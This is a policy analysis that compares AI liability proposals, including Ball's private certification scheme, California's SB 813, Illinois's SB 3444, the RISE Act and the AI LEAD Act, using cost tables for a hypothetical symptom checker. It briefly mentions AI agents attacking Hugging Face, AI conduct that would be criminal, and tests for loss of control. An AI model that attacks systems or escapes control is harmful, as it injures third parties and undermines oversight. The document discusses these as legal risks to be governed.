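If AI firms pay for more of the harm they cause, they have more reason to weaken useful features. If they pay for less, they have less reason to be careful. Simply raising or lowering the amount therefore eases one problem by worsening the other. Three questions help to compare rules that try to do better:

- Would firms stop weakening features that do more good than harm?
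- Would they still have a reason to prevent harm?
- Would they test their products and disclose what they find?

### Protection in exchange for certification

Under a plan that Dean Ball set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers could earn protection from some lawsuits by meeting private safety standards:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
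2. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier, which publishes standards and audits the developer every year.
3. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that others cause by misusing its AI.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission audits the certifiers too, and can revoke their licenses.

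Ball compares AI with the telephone network. If a swindler finds victims by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Courts usually limit liability to harms a firm could reasonably foresee, but Ball argues that this limit means little for a product as general as intelligence. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that ran partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, much as DuPont was after Vitek went bankrupt. The phone comparison is weakened by the fact that a chatbot may write the swindler's words, whereas a phone company only carries them.

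Certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to compete is to be lenient. Ball's main safeguard is that when a certifier loses its license, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. He also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI firms and limiting how many staff come from the industry. But if one certifier covered most of the leading firms, the commission might hesitate to revoke its license, because that would expose all those firms to lawsuits at once.

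The protection would not cover a firm's own use of its models, so people could still sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It would also not block suits under consumer-protection statutes, which most of the states suing OpenAI have used.

The plan would do little to restore the features that liability is most likely to have weakened. A patient who follows a symptom checker's advice has not misused it, and Ring's problem in Illinois is a statute. The protection would matter most for requests such as help with hacking, which firms have good reason to restrict even if nobody can sue. The plan does better on testing, because developers would have to undergo annual audits. Ball wants oversight to cover the whole firm rather than a single model because developers update their models almost weekly.

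### Bills that would limit lawsuits

California considered a much broader protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzed a version of the bill that would have let a company defeat any claim for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the AI, unless the company had caused the harm intentionally. The protection would have applied to ordinary use as well as misuse, and to both developers and businesses that deployed AI. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there.

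This version would have removed the legal reason to weaken a symptom checker and most of the legal reason to make it safe. The committee warned that a company could put self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious faults, and that if one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also expected companies to avoid examining products that were already certified, because the findings might help prove intent.

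The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent victims, argued that courts could already give a company credit for following good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were poor. The Children's Advocacy Institute also opposed the protection. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce disliked its vague terms, and the Chamber and the trade group TechNet thought the bill shut industry out of the certifying bodies.

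The bill's author then softened the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. The legislature later dropped the presumption too, according to the summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The governor signed the pared-down bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state must set criteria for approving independent auditors by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could still reduce over-deterrence a little by giving firms a standard to aim for. But the law leaves open how much weight an audit deserves, so a cautious firm might not rely on one.

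Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded developers of very large models from liability only for certain disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The disaster would have had to involve weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, or conduct by the AI itself that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol and report its test results, and could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

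Under SB 3444, a firm might have had to pay after an attack that injured 99 people but not after one that injured 100. One of Ball's milder variants does the reverse, protecting firms below a threshold such as $500 million of damage and reducing or ending the protection above it. SB 3444 would have weakened liability for catastrophes, where liability is already weak, and done nothing for ordinary degraded features, because a wrong answer about a blood test would never meet the bill's definition of harm.

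The bill required some disclosure, but a developer could skip the protocol and report for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from a model it had already assessed. Each small update in a long series might qualify for this exemption, even if the updates added up to a large change.

OpenAI testified for the Illinois bill SB 3444, and the legislator who introduced it called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants larger damages for near misses, called its approach "pretty indefensible", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability protection and had simply been silent about it. The Senate sent the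 bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit law that the governor signed in July.

US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client, provided the developer publishes technical information about the model. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. This suits a diagnostic tool in a hospital, because a doctor can check the answer and usually has malpractice insurance. But it could leave the public with worse symptom checkers, because a maker protected only for professional use would have more reason to sell the full version to hospitals and offer patients a degraded one.

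### A bill that would make suing easier

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products, settling the argument over whether a chatbot is one. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, people could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill would also restrict unfair waivers of liability, so firms could rely less on their terms of use. Unlike the original version of New York's S7263, it would require plaintiffs to show that something was wrong with the product, its warnings or the firm's promises.

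The bill would also let state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, and it would cover harm that happened before it passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Liability for past harm can compensate victims but can't make anyone more careful.

The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it would encourage companies to design for safety from the start instead of after release. The bill would probably have that effect, and it would make ignorance less useful as a defense. Whether it would also lead firms to weaken useful features depends on how courts compare a product with a safer alternative. Two more senators became cosponsors in March 2026, but WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest action.

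Florida's attorney general wants a state law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Many of those crimes would be the kind of misuse for which Ball wants to protect developers from liability.

### Rules from other industries

| Rule | Would it stop firms weakening features? | Would it keep pressure on them? | Would it encourage testing? |
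|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on suits | Slightly | Yes, until the limit | No |
| Defense for approved products | Yes, for risks the regulator checks | Only as much as the regulator demands | Yes, before approval |
| No-fault compensation fund | Yes, if every firm pays the same rate | Only if careless firms pay more | Slightly |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Yes, especially on small firms | Yes, if insurers set premiums by test results |

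The 1994 aircraft law sets a time limit on liability of 18 years from an aircraft's delivery. A chatbot that changes every week has no comparable date. If each update restarted the clock, the limit would almost never protect a product in regular use. Counting from the day the chatbot gave the answer would be simpler, but a short limit would then bar a claim by a patient whose illness took years to appear. AI firms also need this protection less than Cessna did, since they can switch off any old model that people haven't downloaded.

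One option is a legal defense for products that a regulator has approved. After *Riegel*, medical device makers had protection for features the FDA had reviewed, but no US regulator approves general-purpose chatbots. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his proposal for mandatory outside tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A legal defense based on those tests should cover only those risks, because nobody would have checked how the model interprets a blood test or talks to a lonely teenager.

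Frequent updates also make approval difficult, because the version a customer uses may not be the one the regulator saw. The original SB 813 would have made certifiers specify how large an update had to be before it needed a new certificate. A developer may have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault if that threshold is too low, but the defense will cover a product that nobody has tested if it is too high.

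**A compensation fund.** Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine compensation program. But vaccines cause fairly few recognized injuries, while a chatbot might contribute to anything from a suicide to a lost court case, and a fund would have to decide what the chatbot contributed for each claim. It could begin with physical injuries from errors such as a wrong drug dose, where the transcript shows what the chatbot advised.

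**Compulsory insurance.** Amir and colleagues propose insurance for AI legal services in which providers with more errors pay higher premiums and injured users receive fixed payments without a long lawsuit. Weekly updates are less of an obstacle here because an insurer could run the same test questions on every new version and adjust the premium. Compulsory cover would also deal with firms with too few assets to care about being sued.

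A law requiring insurance would not stop firms from weakening features, however, because premiums based on the harms a product causes would favor a weakened symptom checker, just as full liability does. And if no insurer would cover symptom checkers, the law would in effect ban them.

### Counting the help as well as the harm

When a plaintiff proposes a safer design, a court can ask how many people that design would leave without help. Someone injured by the full symptom checker in the invented example might argue that its maker should have sold the degraded version. That version would have spared 90 people from injury but left 800 others without help, so the court would reject the argument. If the app were medically useless, the full version would cause 90 extra injuries with no benefit, and the court would find it defective.

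The table compares the firm's profit under this rule with its profit under full liability and under a no-fault fund. It assumes that the fund replaces lawsuits, that the firm pays a $2 million tax whichever version it sells, and that courts that count lost help never find the degraded version defective.

| Rule | Useful app, full | Useful app, degraded | Useless app, full | Useless app, degraded |
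|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for every harm | −$25m | $1m | −$25m | $1m |
| Court counts lost help | $5m | $4m | −$25m | $4m |
| Fund with a flat tax | $3m | $2m | $3m | $2m |

If courts count the help people lose when an app is weakened, the firm sells the full version of the useful app and the degraded version of the useless one. Making the firm pay a fixed share of harms could not produce both results. With the fund, the firm sells the full version of both apps, because its tax is the same however many people it injures. Charging the firm for each injury would restore its incentive to be careful, but also its incentive to weaken the useful app.

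A court that considers the help people would lose under a safer design can still require improvements. Suppose the firm could spend $500,000 to reduce the harms caused by the full version from 100 to 40, while still averting just as many. The improved version would be safer without depriving anyone of help, so the court would find the original defective. The firm would make the improvement and earn $4.5 million. But if the improvement cost more than $1 million, the degraded version would be more profitable, since nobody can sue over help the firm withholds.

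The rule also has to be predictable. As before, the firm will choose the degraded version if it sees more than a 1 in 30 chance of losing in court. A jury that has just read an injured person's transcript may give little weight to a thousand people who avoided an illness and never came to court. A legislature could reduce this risk by bringing back SB 813's presumption of reasonable care, but only for firms whose independent auditor had weighed the product's benefits against its harms before the injury.

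Measuring the benefits would be difficult. A firm can randomly offer users different versions of a chatbot, but it would need their later health records to know which version helped more. It would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits. Even if the evidence were good, the 100 people injured by a useful app would receive nothing under this rule, so a legislature might also want a compensation fund.

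### Protecting firms that look for faults

A legislature could also bar plaintiffs from using a firm's safety tests to seek punitive damages if the firm ran them in good faith, gave the results to an outside auditor and acted on them promptly. But in the earlier example of a chatbot with a possible hidden flaw, removing punitive damages was not enough to make the firm fix the flaw, while punishing it for failing to test was. This protection would therefore work best alongside a duty to test.

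The protection could also depend on what a firm lets outsiders see. Anthropic's June 2026 regulatory framework would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own review and be largely free to say what they found, apart from confidential details. Anthropic designed this for catastrophic risks, but a legislature could apply the same condition to health advice or companion chatbots. A firm that wanted protection for its tests would then have to let an evaluator compare the product with the model behind it.
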